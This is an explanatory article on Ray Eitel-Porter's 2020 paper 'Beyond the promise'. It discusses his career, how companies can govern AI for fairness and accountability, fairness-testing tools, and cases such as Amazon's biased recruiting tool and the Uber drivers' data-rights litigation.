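# Ray Eitel-Porter's work on implementing ethical AI at Accenture

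## Who Ray Eitel-Porter is and what problem they set out to solve

Ray Eitel-Porter is an adviser on responsible AI, the practice of designing and using AI so that it treats people fairly and its harms stay under control. Eitel-Porter worked for about eleven years at Accenture, a consulting and technology services firm with roughly half a million employees in 2020, ending as its global lead for responsible AI. By then companies, universities and trade unions were writing lists of ethical principles for AI. In *Beyond the promise*, Eitel-Porter (2020) argued that such lists are not enough unless a company makes its staff follow them through required checks, approvals and records.

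### Career

Eitel-Porter came to ethical AI from business. Cambridge Advance Online's *Ray Eitel-Porter* lists master's degrees in modern languages and business administration. In a 2019 profile, DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*, Eitel-Porter describes working for a management consultancy, founding and running a software business, leading sales and marketing for consumer products, and then joining a specialist analytics firm. Eitel-Porter joined Accenture as a managing director in 2013 and led the UK side of Applied Intelligence, the part of the firm that sells data and AI work to clients.

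TechTarget's biography, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, also lists leading Accenture's responsible AI group for Europe and ordinary client projects such as supply chain analytics for a manufacturer. Concerns about data privacy first drew Eitel-Porter to responsible AI, according to the notes to a podcast interview, AMIA's *Episode 50* (2026). In the DataIQ profile, Eitel-Porter suspected that 2019 might bring "impactful and well-publicised failures" in the ethical use of AI, and also named ethics as the field's greatest cause for optimism.

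Eitel-Porter also held two outside roles in the same years. TechTarget credits Eitel-Porter with leading the formation of Accenture's alliance with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Accenture (2020) dates the joint work to 2017 and mentions study groups on fairness in algorithmic decisions. On 29 October 2020 the two organisations extended the arrangement by five years. Eitel-Porter also chaired the UK's Data Skills Taskforce and, as chair, wrote the foreword to its briefing, Windsor's *Data Skills for the Future*. In the DataIQ profile Eitel-Porter calls it the government's taskforce, but techUK's *The Data Skills Taskforce launch the Data Skills Portal* describes it as an independent forum in which a government department sits alongside businesses and the Turing Institute. The taskforce focused on the supply of people who can work with data,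 and ethics was at most a side matter.

Rumman Chowdhury, who held the global post before Eitel-Porter, joined Accenture in 2017 to build its worldwide responsible AI practice and left in November 2020, according to Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021). Eitel-Porter had the title by 30 July 2021, according to the announcement of a radio interview, TechCentral.ie's *Accenture's Ray Eitel-Porter on ethical AI* (2021). The handover therefore probably happened in those eight months. If so, Eitel-Porter wrote *Beyond the promise* before taking the post, most likely as the European lead.

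Eitel-Porter left full-time work at Accenture in 2024 to write and advise independently but remains a senior adviser to the company, according to IRM UK's *Ray Eitel-Porter*. Eitel-Porter also founded a consultancy, Lumyz Advisory, and holds a research post at Jesus College, Cambridge. A book, *Governing the Machine*, followed in October 2025. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's biography, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, credits Eitel-Porter with designing Accenture's own AI compliance programme. The speaker agency Champions Speakers calls it "one of the first large-scale AI compliance programmes" and its designer a pioneer, but this is sales copy and offers no comparison with what other firms had at the time. Short biographies like these are decent evidence for titles and dates but not for achievements.

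### The article and its thesis

Eitel-Porter published *Beyond the promise: implementing ethical AI* online on 6 October 2020, free to read. The eight-page paper appears in the first issue of the journal *AI and Ethics*. That issue belongs to the 2021 volume, so some lists, including Cambridge Advance Online's, date the paper 2021. "Ethical AI" in the title means the same as responsible AI.

Eitel-Porter argues in the abstract that a company needs ethical principles before it can use AI responsibly, but that principles alone "are not sufficient" to ensure responsible use. Eitel-Porter also makes a stronger claim, that "Ethical standards only have value when put into practice." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a published principle gives employees and customers something to hold the company to even if nobody enforces it. Eitel-Porter argues that companies also need governance controls,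 which are checks, approvals or records that make people follow a stated principle. Eitel-Porter wants these controls to be mandatory and managed by software that keeps an audit trail, a stored record of who decided what about an AI system, when and why.

The second half is the business claim that the same controls help a company get more out of its AI. A firm with a handful of models can leave them with the people who built them and keep track of them in a spreadsheet. As the number of models grows, new teams inherit systems they did not write, and may lose sight of what a model was for or what data went into it. Those teams then need the same documentation as an ethics reviewer. This is plausible, and it gives executives who are not persuaded by the ethical case a reason to adopt controls. But a control could make a model fairer and still slow a company down.

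*Beyond the promise* is a practitioner's argument, supported by news stories, figures from the research firm Gartner and from Accenture's own surveys, and one anonymous client case. Eitel-Porter ran no experiment and did not compare companies that have such controls with companies that lack them. Accenture holds the copyright. The text ends with a disclaimer saying that its contents are general information, may not reflect the latest developments and are not legal or audit advice. A paragraph advertising Accenture's services follows.

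Accenture clearly has a commercial interest in Eitel-Porter's advice. Its 2020 statement on the Turing partnership describes Applied Intelligence as its "approach to scaling AI for our clients", and one of Eitel-Porter's recommendations is to start from question catalogues that consultancies supply. This interest doesn't make the advice bad, and someone in Eitel-Porter's job sees the inside of many companies' AI projects. But the article's claims about what governance achieves need support from other sources.

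### Which harms the article covers

Eitel-Porter defines responsible AI as "the practice of using AI with good intention" to empower employees and businesses and to affect customers and society fairly. The most important word in this definition is "fairly", because nearly every company would meet the standard of good intention, and the problem Eitel-Porter goes on to describe is harm that companies cause without meaning to.

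Eitel-Porter excludes AI built or used to do harm, such as autonomous weapons and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). On unintended harm, the article covers only trust, fairness and privacy, and leaves out data security. Its scope therefore includes a model that infers something private about a customer, but not the theft of a customer database.

Eitel-Porter sorts what remains into three risks. The first is that an AI system puts the company in breach of rules on employment, data privacy, financial services or health and safety. The example is Amazon's recruiting tool, but the article gets a date wrong. Citing Reuters, Eitel-Porter writes that Amazon's machine learning team halted the tool's development in 2015. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the original report, describes a longer history for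 the tool.

Amazon began building programs to review applicants' résumés in 2014. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. Most of the training résumés, which covered ten years of applications, came from men, and the models learned to rate men more highly. They marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings were not gender-neutral. It edited the programs to neutralise those terms, but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The article's date of 2015 is therefore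 when Amazon discovered the bias, and the project seems to have ended a year or more later.

Amazon abandoned the recruiting tool for other reasons besides bias, although Eitel-Porter presents bias as the reason. Dastin's five anonymous sources said that the tool also recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs and that its results were close to random. They said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

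Dastin reports no court or regulator finding against Amazon, so the case falls just short as an example of compliance risk. Critics of automated hiring, among them Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union, conceded to Dastin that suing an employer over it could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never know that a machine had scored them. That difficulty lowers the company's legal risk, but it also strengthens the case for internal checks, because outsiders would struggle to find the problem. Dastin does not say how Amazon's staff found the bias, so his story doesn't show whether a mandatory review would have caught it sooner.

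The second risk is damage to the brand, which can follow when an AI system breaks a social norm, even if it breaks no law. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Some users fed it racist and inflammatory language, the bot repeated it, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologising for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Although those users corrupted the bot on purpose, the case still counts as unintended harm for Eitel-Porter because Microsoft meant well and had not prepared for malicious users.

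Alongside Tay, Eitel-Porter cites a case from the same year in which Amazon at first offered same-day delivery mainly in white, affluent parts of the United States. The apparent cause was an algorithm that weighed the concentration of Prime subscribers and the distance to warehouses, and predicted that areas with large ethnic minority populations would be unprofitable.

The third risk comes from tools that a company buys but cannot inspect. Eitel-Porter reports that Accenture came across an organisation using outside suppliers' algorithms without understanding in detail how they worked, and that an independent review then found biases that could have caused legal and reputational trouble. The article does not identify the organisation, the tool or the kind of bias, so nobody can check the case. The risk is clear even without this example, because a company is responsible for the decisions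 it makes with a supplier's model, and it cannot test that model for bias if it has no means of examining it.

Eitel-Porter asks how a model affects employees as well as customers, including whether it eliminates jobs or makes the working day worse, and cites a group of UK Uber drivers who had gone to court over the company's driver app. The drivers alleged that Uber told them too little about its automated decisions and profiling, in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. This mattered to them because the way the app assigned jobs largely determined what they could earn.

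### Six pitfalls

Eitel-Porter traces these outcomes to six common failings in how companies develop and run AI. The first is rushed development, where a team cuts corners to meet a deadline and delivers something that appears to work. The second is a lack of technical understanding, which Eitel-Porter thinks is common because data science skills are scarce in IT departments. This often leads to the third, poor quality assurance, where applications are sometimes tested by their own developers or by independent testers who don't know enough to recognise a problem.

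A model can also give unexpected results when people use it outside its intended setting, because its programmers never accounted for the variables that matter there. A company that combines or collects more data than the model requires raises its risk of breaching privacy rules such as the GDPR. Eitel-Porter advises companies to gather only what the model needs, although the usual temptation in analytics is to gather everything in case it proves useful.

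The last pitfall is that employees who notice something wrong may be reluctant to report it. Eitel-Porter wants a clear route for raising concerns, some assurance that managers will act on them, and no penalty for those who raise them. This pitfall affects all the others, because the people closest to a rushed or badly tested model are often the first who could know about it.

The six pitfalls do not include unrepresentative training data, which was the problem at Amazon. Elsewhere in the article, Eitel-Porter treats data selection as a source of bias, along with faulty design and faulty calculation. But the pitfalls are mostly management failings, which fits the article's proposed remedy of better management.

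### Five principles

Eitel-Porter considers the principles themselves largely settled. Organisations word their lists differently, but the lists generally share five items, each of which comes down to something a reviewer can ask about a model:

- Fairness: do any factors influence the model's results that should not? Should different groups of people get similar results, and do they?
- Accountability: who is responsible, up the chain of command, for dealing with a result that may be biased or wrong?
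- Transparency: do we understand how the model works?
- Explainability: can we say in non-technical language why the model arrived at a given output?
- Privacy: does the model guard against inferences that would breach someone's privacy?

Transparency and explainability differ in practice. An engineer may understand in general how a lending model works but still be unable to tell an applicant why it turned down their mortgage. Companies that buy black-box tools from suppliers lack even that general understanding, so those tools fail on transparency too. Accountability is different because it depends on who in the company is responsible for the model, which testing can't show.

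The questions don't define a passing answer. To apply the fairness question, a data scientist still has to know which groups to compare, how similar their results must be, and what happens to the project if the results aren't similar enough. Eitel-Porter says the principles should produce a responsible model "if followed", and he stresses that condition. On their own, the principles are "only a sign post", and someone in the company needs the authority to decide what they require in a particular case.

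## Setting up AI governance in a company

Eitel-Porter gives that authority to particular people in the company and wants everyone else to follow set procedures. *Beyond the promise* sets out the organisational work in numbered steps. The publisher's web version skips Step 4, so it has seven steps although the last is Step 8. Eitel-Porter is fairly clear about what a company should do at each step but less clear about who should do it. He says little about how anyone would notice that it had failed.

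### Principles that fit the company

A company starts by choosing its principles. Eitel-Porter suggests borrowing from existing frameworks, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and the guidelines by a House of Lords committee and the European Commission's expert group. The company then adapts them by asking what its core values are, how its AI might reflect them, which ethical issues are most serious for it, and what its strategic goals are. For example, a chemicals manufacturer that already prioritizes safety in its operations should include safety in its AI principles. Senior leaders presumably choose and adapt the principles, since Eitel-Porter later refers to policies "developed by the leadership".

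The company has to choose how far to adapt a borrowed list of principles to its own strategy. Adapting the list may make it more meaningful to staff, but the company may then leave out whatever would be inconvenient. None of Eitel-Porter's questions is about what the people affected by the AI would want. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue that the company should negotiate its code with those people. They also compare ethical principles to a constitution, which nobody expects to regulate medical appliances directly. On this view, principles can be general as long as someone works out the detail.

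*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler and Basl, 2019) gives an example of that level of detail for a financial firm. The firm values fairness, so it adopts a principle against treating applicants differently because of their names or neighbourhoods. It then commits to telling applicants which factors decided their case. If a company can't derive a similarly specific commitment from its principles, or can't think of a project they would rule out, this step has probably failed.

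### The ethics board

The second step is to create an ethics board of subject and ethics experts, which advises on and approves the company's AI strategy and particular uses of AI. Its scope depends on the company's size and objectives. Eitel-Porter gives little more detail, though he writes in the abstract that the board also oversees the whole governance framework. The word "approval" suggests that the board can refuse, but he doesn't say who appoints its members, whether any come from outside the company, or what happens if a business unit goes ahead after a refusal.

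Accenture had published much fuller advice a year earlier, in the report by Sandler and Basl, two philosophers at Northeastern University. They describe a range of powers the committee could have. In the weakest version, teams choose whether to consult the committee and can ignore its recommendations. In the strongest, teams must consult it, and it can halt a product launch until they have dealt with the ethical problems. Sandler and Basl think the strong version may suit only sensitive projects, because it could be too burdensome for the rest, and they suggest that a single committee member could clear low-risk cases.

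To keep the committee independent, they suggest including a member from outside the organisation, banning retaliation against members, and voting anonymously. They also suggest auditing the committee, for instance by submitting test cases. They don't recommend a single design, and in 2019 they knew of no data or AI ethics committee with an established record of working well.

Some boards have failed over matters that Eitel-Porter leaves open. In 2019 Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, because of protests over its membership. In 2022 most members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

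A company can bind itself more tightly than that. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has a contract with the board and funds it several years ahead through a separate trust. Anthropic gave a trust special shares with the power to elect some of the company's directors. These structures are legally separate from management, so managers cannot simply abolish them. The shares bind a company more strongly than a contract does, because a company that breaks a contract can often just pay compensation.

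Few companies are likely to give away that much control, and an internal board has advantages of its own. Its members know how the company works and can find things out by asking colleagues. But senior managers can dismiss them or close the board.

Some internal boards have the power to stop a project. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them, including all those in health care and finance, had a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and the other three could only advise.

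Review times varied widely. A finance interviewee described near-instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones, while a health interviewee said the full process could take over a year. So a company can give a board the power to stop launches and still release products, at least in sectors that are used to regulation. The interviews can't establish whether the boards prevented any harm, and no interviewee could give a clear threshold for success.

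A board that never changes a project, or that learns of products after their launch, is probably there for show. A low refusal rate alone is harder to interpret, because teams may drop their worst ideas before submitting them.

### Who decides, and how the company records it

The third step is to set up a governance structure, a process for making and documenting decisions about responsible AI. If a company already has a governance structure, as banks do, Eitel-Porter advises adapting it. Employees know the existing procedures and will probably feel more comfortable using them to report concerns. The company also avoids duplicated work and competing sources of authority. If a bank had one committee for financial risk and another for AI ethics, a team launching a lending model could take it to whichever was more lenient.

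Ten of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that integration with existing governance was a condition of success. It was the condition they named most often. Finance staff said that algorithm review fitted well into the risk management they already had.

A bank's risk committee, however, exists largely to protect the bank, and a model can treat applicants unfairly for years without harming the bank. A committee adapted to govern AI therefore has to consider new questions and probably needs new members. Eitel-Porter's approach is also less useful to a company with no existing structure to adapt, such as a young software firm.

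The structure must also make clear who makes the decision when a technically better model is ethically or legally worse. Eitel-Porter's example is car insurance. In the data, women are less likely than men to be involved in accidents, but insurers program their pricing models to ignore this to comply with regulations. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, expects claims of £400 a year from each woman and £600 from each man, and charges just enough to cover claims.

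| Invented figures, per driver | Expected claims | Price using sex | Price ignoring sex | Effect of ignoring sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | £400 | £400 | £500 | Loses £100 |
| Men | £600 | £600 | £500 | Gains £100 |

The single price is £500, the average of £400 and £600. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the insurer collects and pays out £1 million under either scheme, so the single price just transfers £100 from each woman to each man. But this holds only while the mix of customers stays the same. If half the women leave because £500 is poor value for them, the insurer collects £750,000 and faces claims of £800,000. To break even, it would have to raise the price to about £533, which might drive away more women.

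Eitel-Porter calls this a "fairly black and white case", because regulation settles it. That makes it a rather easy test of a governance structure. Without a rule, someone would have to choose between charging each group what it costs and charging everyone the same, and both have some claim to be fair. Either way, Eitel-Porter wants the decision in the audit trail, in case a customer or regulator challenges it later. An invented record for this decision, to remove sex from the pricing model and charge everyone £500, might read:

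- **Who:** The director of motor pricing made the decision. The head of compliance reviewed it.
- **When:** 2 March 2020, before the model went live.
- **Why:** Regulations forbid pricing by sex. The company accepts a less accurate model, and accepts that women will pay £100 more than their expected claims and men £100 less. The pricing team will check whether other data, such as occupation, bring the difference back indirectly.

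With the record, the company can give a real answer to a customer who complains about the £100, and a regulator can see whom to question, though the decision may still be wrong. If nobody can produce such a record, or two managers each believe the other made the decision, the structure has failed. Morley and colleagues ask employees to document the same things (why, when and by whom), but in public. Eitel-Porter's record stays inside the company until somebody challenges the decision, so it is much less help to customers who don't know there is anything to challenge.

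### Training by role

The company should find out what its staff don't know before training them in its policies and procedures, its tools for assessing impact and risk, and the basics of AI. Eitel-Porter varies the content by role. Senior leaders learn why responsible AI matters so they can set an example. Middle managers learn how the issues could affect their projects and which procedures apply. Data scientists learn that controlling for fairness and bias is complex and takes specialist skills.

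A company has to decide how much of this to make compulsory. Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people, only one of whom worked for an organisation that was even developing such training. Ten thought it would be useful, but some expected it to be superficial, and four expected staff to resist more training unless it bore directly on their work. Training people by role is a sensible way to address that resistance.

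Training data scientists to recognize that fairness takes specialist skills doesn't give them those skills, so the company also needs specialists they can consult. High completion rates would be weak evidence that the training worked. Asking a project manager some months later who has to approve the next model would be a better test.

### Red teams and fire wardens

Eitel-Porter next suggests two ways for the company to stress-test its governance through independent challenge. A red team is a group of data scientists who search the company's models and their results for bias and unintended effects. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies pay hackers to test their defences by attacking them. A fire warden is an employee trained to raise the alarm about an AI problem and escalate it by a set procedure, as an office fire warden would for a fire.

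The red team looks for problems, which takes technical skill. Fire wardens have other jobs and act on what they come across, so they mainly need to know the procedure and be close to the work. At Amazon, a red team could have fed the recruiting tool pairs of résumés that differed only in the word "women's". A fire warden among the recruiters could have reported that the tool kept recommending unqualified people. A company that can afford only one should consider where its problems are likely to show. Bias in a pricing model may be visible only to an analyst with the data, whereas staff who answer complaints may be the first to notice a rude chatbot.

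By 2020, Microsoft had an escalation route similar to the fire warden's. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises Jessica Cussins Newman's case study of AETHER, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee. Employees could raise concerns through a line called Ask-AETHER, and the committee wrote reports on them. The summary includes no results on AETHER's effect.

Red team members and fire wardens are both employees, which limits how independent their challenges can be. A red team has an obvious reason to be lenient if it reports to the manager whose models it tests. It would be worrying if fire wardens repeatedly raised concerns to managers and never got an answer.

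### Metrics, and too many of them

Eitel-Porter expects business units to abandon the principles under daily pressure unless the company measures whether staff follow them and whether the principles do any good. Eitel-Porter also warns that measuring too much can slow AI development. The only support given for this warning is the name of Britain's advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which is not evidence. The warning is still reasonable, because every measure takes someone's time and staff tend to work towards whatever their managers count.

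Finding a meaningful measure of a board's success is harder. The boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues counted reviews, approvals, registered tools and overdue findings, and one treated the absence of public failures as success. Most of these figures measure how busy a board is. The absence of public failures is closer to the goal, but it could also be due to luck. One interviewee said that responsible AI teams were often among the first to lose their jobs because they had little to show on the usual performance measures.

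*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) used an anonymous survey to ask practitioners for cases where an organisation had abandoned an AI system, and for cases where it had carried on although the practitioner thought it should have stopped. A company might learn more from these two questions. The second covers failures that a board's own statistics would miss.

### Dissent and diversity

The last step is to make disagreement safe and to avoid teams whose members all have similar backgrounds. Eitel-Porter treats dissent as the fallback when communication breaks down, leaders fail or a risk assessment goes wrong. Managers must decide whether to let people report anonymously, which protects the employee but makes the report harder to follow up. A company that receives no complaints may have good models or staff who are afraid to speak up, and an anonymous survey is one of the few ways to find out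 which.

On diversity, Eitel-Porter cites a 2019 study by the AI Now Institute, which warned that a mostly white and male field could reproduce existing biases. He also takes an example from Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*: most offices are five degrees too cold for women, because the formula used to set the temperature was based on the metabolism of a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kg. The underlying problem in this example is unrepresentative data. A more varied team might have questioned the formula sooner, but so might anyone who had measured how women felt in those offices. Diversity makes such questions more likely, but the company still has to test its models on different groups.

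### Whether insiders are enough

All seven steps depend on managers' willingness to back them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give good reason to doubt that willingness in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. They interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of them current or former members of responsible AI initiatives at technology companies, and observed industry workshops and training. The practitioners had little support from senior leaders and relied on persuasion and diplomacy to get engineers to listen. Product launches took priority, and company targets favoured work that was easier to measure than ethics. Frequent reorganisations made it harder to maintain the working relationships practitioners needed.

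Eitel-Porter's article supports a good reply to this, although the reply is an inference and not one he gave. These practitioners had to persuade people because nobody was obliged to listen. Eitel-Porter mainly calls for compulsory controls, and an engineer who needs a signature before launch can't ignore the person who signs. The study also covers technology companies, while Hadley and colleagues found stronger boards in finance and health care.

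The reply works only if leaders impose the controls and keep them when they become expensive. Ali and colleagues think government regulation could supply the missing incentive. Hadley and colleagues interviewed a more mixed group, and 13 of the 17 people still described a tension between responsible AI and profit.

More recent studies have mixed findings. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) looked at practitioners choosing between early ideas for AI products. They rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds, and they raised ethics during the commercial discussion rather than after it. This is encouraging for internal review, at least while ideas are still easy to drop.

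*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations under competitive pressure. All had governance frameworks, ethics initiatives and stated commitments, yet ethical review had limited authority to change strategic decisions when the pressure was high. Four cases can't establish how common this is, but they are a problem for Eitel-Porter because he can't reply that these organisations had only principles.

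Morley and colleagues also see problems with relying on outsiders instead. External auditors often examine only one part of a system, usually after launch, and may lack the access or computing power to do it properly. Employees may also stop thinking about ethics if it becomes somebody else's job. Internal auditors can see everything, but they have a conflict of interest.

Morley and colleagues therefore divide the work between an independent board and the company's employees. The board develops the ethical code, sets the process that staff must follow, and regularly audits the company's conduct. The process includes a way to shut down a system that breaches the code. Employees decide what the principles mean for a particular system, choose the tools, and document their reasons. The software company SAP has a milder version. According to IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era*, its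 external advisory board reviews high-risk uses and suggests changes to its AI ethics policy.

Eitel-Porter could accept this division and keep all seven steps, since none of them rules out an outside board. However, Morley and colleagues had only a partial pilot under way, and they too left open who should decide to stop a harmful project. A company has to settle that before the first dispute. The article does not suggest this use, but Eitel-Porter's decision record would help if a chief executive overruled the board, because the company would have a written record of who did so, when and why.

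## Checking AI systems before and after launch

Eitel-Porter wants a similar written record for every AI model a company builds. *Beyond the promise* divides a model's life into three stages: choosing data and building the model, preparing it for live use, and managing it after launch. The article illustrates the last stage with a diagnostic tool at a hospital whose patients are mostly young. The same tool can illustrate the earlier stages, although Eitel-Porter doesn't describe how the hospital built it.

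### Sign-off during building

While the team is choosing its data and building the model, an independent reviewer must sign off its written answers to a set of structured questions. Eitel-Porter groups the questions under three headings:

- **System:** Is it responsible to build this at all? Is the technical approach sensible, and does the model work well?
- **Bias:** Is the team using the data appropriately? Does it understand how the model behaves, and is that behaviour fair? Could the setting around the tool introduce bias?
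- **Transparency:** Does the team understand its data and document them? Can it explain the model? Does it monitor and measure the tool enough?

A company can start with a consultancy's catalogue of questions, explanations and typical answers, and adapt the questions to its own situation. Software can then send the documents to the reviewer and block the next stage until the reviewer approves them.

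The typical answers save time, but they also make it easy for a team to copy one that sounds right. At the hospital, the reviewer should notice that the training data include few older patients. The reviewer is much more likely to notice this if the team has to report results by age than if it only has to say whether the model is fair.

### Accenture's fairness tool

Accenture had a tool that could produce such figures. It grew out of a five-day study group at the Turing Institute in April 2018, part of the partnership that Eitel-Porter reportedly helped to set up. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report* describes experiments on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Later that year, Chowdhury and Mulani (2018), in *Auditing algorithms for bias*, explained how Accenture's version worked:

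1. The user names the sensitive variables, such as gender, and the tool measures how strongly they influence the other variables. Insurance Journal (2018) gives the example of race and postcode. If the two are closely linked, removing race from a model isn't enough.
2. The tool compares the model's errors across groups and applies a statistical correction to make them more alike. The user chooses how far to correct.
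3. The tool equalises the false positive rate across groups. In lending, this is the share of people who wouldn't repay but whom the model approves anyway.

The tool also shows how each correction affects the model's accuracy. Accuracy often falls, but when Chowdhury first demonstrated the tool in public, on German credit data, making the error rates more equal improved accuracy.

The user has to make these choices because some definitions of fairness conflict. The study group cites a formula by the researcher Alexandra Chouldechova, which in slightly simplified notation is:

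false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two groups 80% of approved applicants repay and the model approves 80% of the people who would repay. If 70% of the first group would repay, its false positive rate, the share of people who wouldn't repay but are approved anyway, is about 47%. If 50% of the second group would repay, its rate is 20%. The lender has treated the groups equally on two measures but very unequally on the third. Software can show this conflict, but someone in the company has to decide which measure matters most.

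The study group recommended further testing before anyone used these methods in decisions that affect people. Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a pilot with Allied Irish Banks but gives no results. Neither document lists Eitel-Porter among the people who worked on the tool.

### The audit file and the phase gate

Before a model goes into production, the team files information about the training data, the code, its answers to the reviewer's questions and the names of the people who approved them. Investigators can use the file as an audit trail if something goes wrong later, and so can any team that inherits the model.

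The project then reaches what Eitel-Porter calls a "hard phase gate" and can't continue until it has passed the required checks and an independent review. The gate is stronger than an ordinary review because a busy team can't launch first and answer questions later.

Eitel-Porter doesn't say what result a model needs to pass, but that choice affects which problems a gate catches. To use invented figures, suppose the hospital's tool detects the disease in 90% of younger patients and 70% of older patients who have it, and that older people make up 10% of patients with the disease. Overall, the tool detects 88% of cases. It would pass a gate that required 85% overall but fail one that required 85% in each age group.

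The hospital also needs enough older patients in its test. With only ten, the tool might detect seven cases. A tool that really detected 90% of cases would find seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, so the result would suggest a problem but not prove one. The hospital would do better to find more older patients' records before launch than to dismiss the gap as noise.

### The Uber drivers' cases

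The drivers' GDPR case over Uber's automated decisions was still in court when Eitel-Porter wrote about it. His description matches a case that British drivers launched in July 2020, which Meyer (2020) reported in *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know*.

The drivers mostly lost at first. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to provide anonymised data about their ratings but refused their other requests as too vague or as a threat to passengers' privacy.

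On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the requests but turned down one driver's. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that companies must tell drivers which factors went into a decision and roughly how much weight each had. Uber couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret, because it could give a partial explanation. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, which Metikoš thinks is too narrow.

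A good audit file would have made it easier for Uber to list those factors and weights. But the dispute was mainly about whether Uber had to disclose information, and a file kept inside the company would not have helped the drivers.

A linked case is a better argument for keeping records. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber replied that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that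 the lower court had accepted this.

Besides the approver's name, the company therefore needs to record what the reviewer looked at, whether they were competent to judge it, and whether they could change the outcome. It needs this record for each serious decision about a person, whereas the file Eitel-Porter describes is mainly about the model.

Weak evidence of human review has become expensive for Uber. In October 2023 a court found that it had not complied with the deactivation ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that this fine followed a separate complaint on behalf of French drivers. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber plans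 to appeal and says a human was always involved in permanent deactivations. The regulator found that some had no human review, a disagreement that good records ought to settle.

### Monitoring after launch

Companies already use software to monitor their live models and alert data scientists when performance moves outside limits the company has set. Eitel-Porter wants companies to use the same kind of system to detect bias. Some of these systems also make small adjustments to the model automatically. A company should log those changes, because the live model may gradually diverge from the one that passed the phase gate.

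In the hospital example, large numbers of older people move into the area. The tool doesn't suit them, and an automated alert tells the maintenance team that the population has changed. Suppose that older people rise from 10% to 40% of patients with the disease:

| Invented figures, per 1,000 patients with the disease | At launch | After the population changes |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients' cases detected | 810 of 900 | 540 of 600 |
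| Older patients' cases detected | 70 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| Overall detection rate | 88% | 82% |
| Missed cases | 120 | 180 |

The tool works just as well as before for each age group, but the hospital misses 60 more cases per 1,000. An alert for overall detection below 85% would fire only once older people made up more than 25% of patients with the disease. Measuring each group separately would show the 20-percentage-point gap at launch.

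With these numbers, the tool worked badly for older patients from the first day, and the change in population only increased how many of them it affected. Eitel-Porter presents the case as bias that emerges over time, but the phase gate should have caught the problem.

Eitel-Porter's alert responds to the age of the population rather than the detection rate, which is practical because the hospital knows its patients' ages immediately. It learns that the tool missed a case only if the patient comes back or another test finds the disease. Until then, the tool seems to miss fewer cases than it does. Banks similarly can't find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

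The hospital could deal with this by giving a second test to a random sample of the patients the tool had cleared, including extra older patients. The Alan Turing Institute similarly suggests that lenders choose in advance the groups most at risk of bias, regularly check the model's results for them, and have a person review their applications alongside the algorithm.

### Accenture's own programme

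In 2020 Eitel-Porter wrote that Accenture applied these principles to its internal AI models, but did not say how many. Accenture says its company-wide programme, which it dates to 2022, tracks where the firm uses AI and for what purpose, assesses each system's risk, and monitors systems after deployment.

An undated case study by Accenture gives the fullest account. The programme has seven principles, which Accenture applies both to its own systems and to its work with clients, partners and suppliers:

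- human by design, which means identifying and managing AI's effects on people
- fairness
- transparency, explainability and accuracy
- safety
- accountability
- legal compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity
- sustainability

Among other things, this list adds cybersecurity and sustainability to the five principles in *Beyond the promise*.

Accenture puts the principles into practice through governance, risk assessment, testing and monitoring. For governance, it set up a decision-making structure, policies and a team from several disciplines. For risk assessment, it reviewed its risks and the relevant regulation, then created a process for screening AI systems. Testing also includes standards for purchasing AI, controls built into the firm's technology, and training by role. Monitoring covers AI systems after deployment and the effectiveness of the programme.

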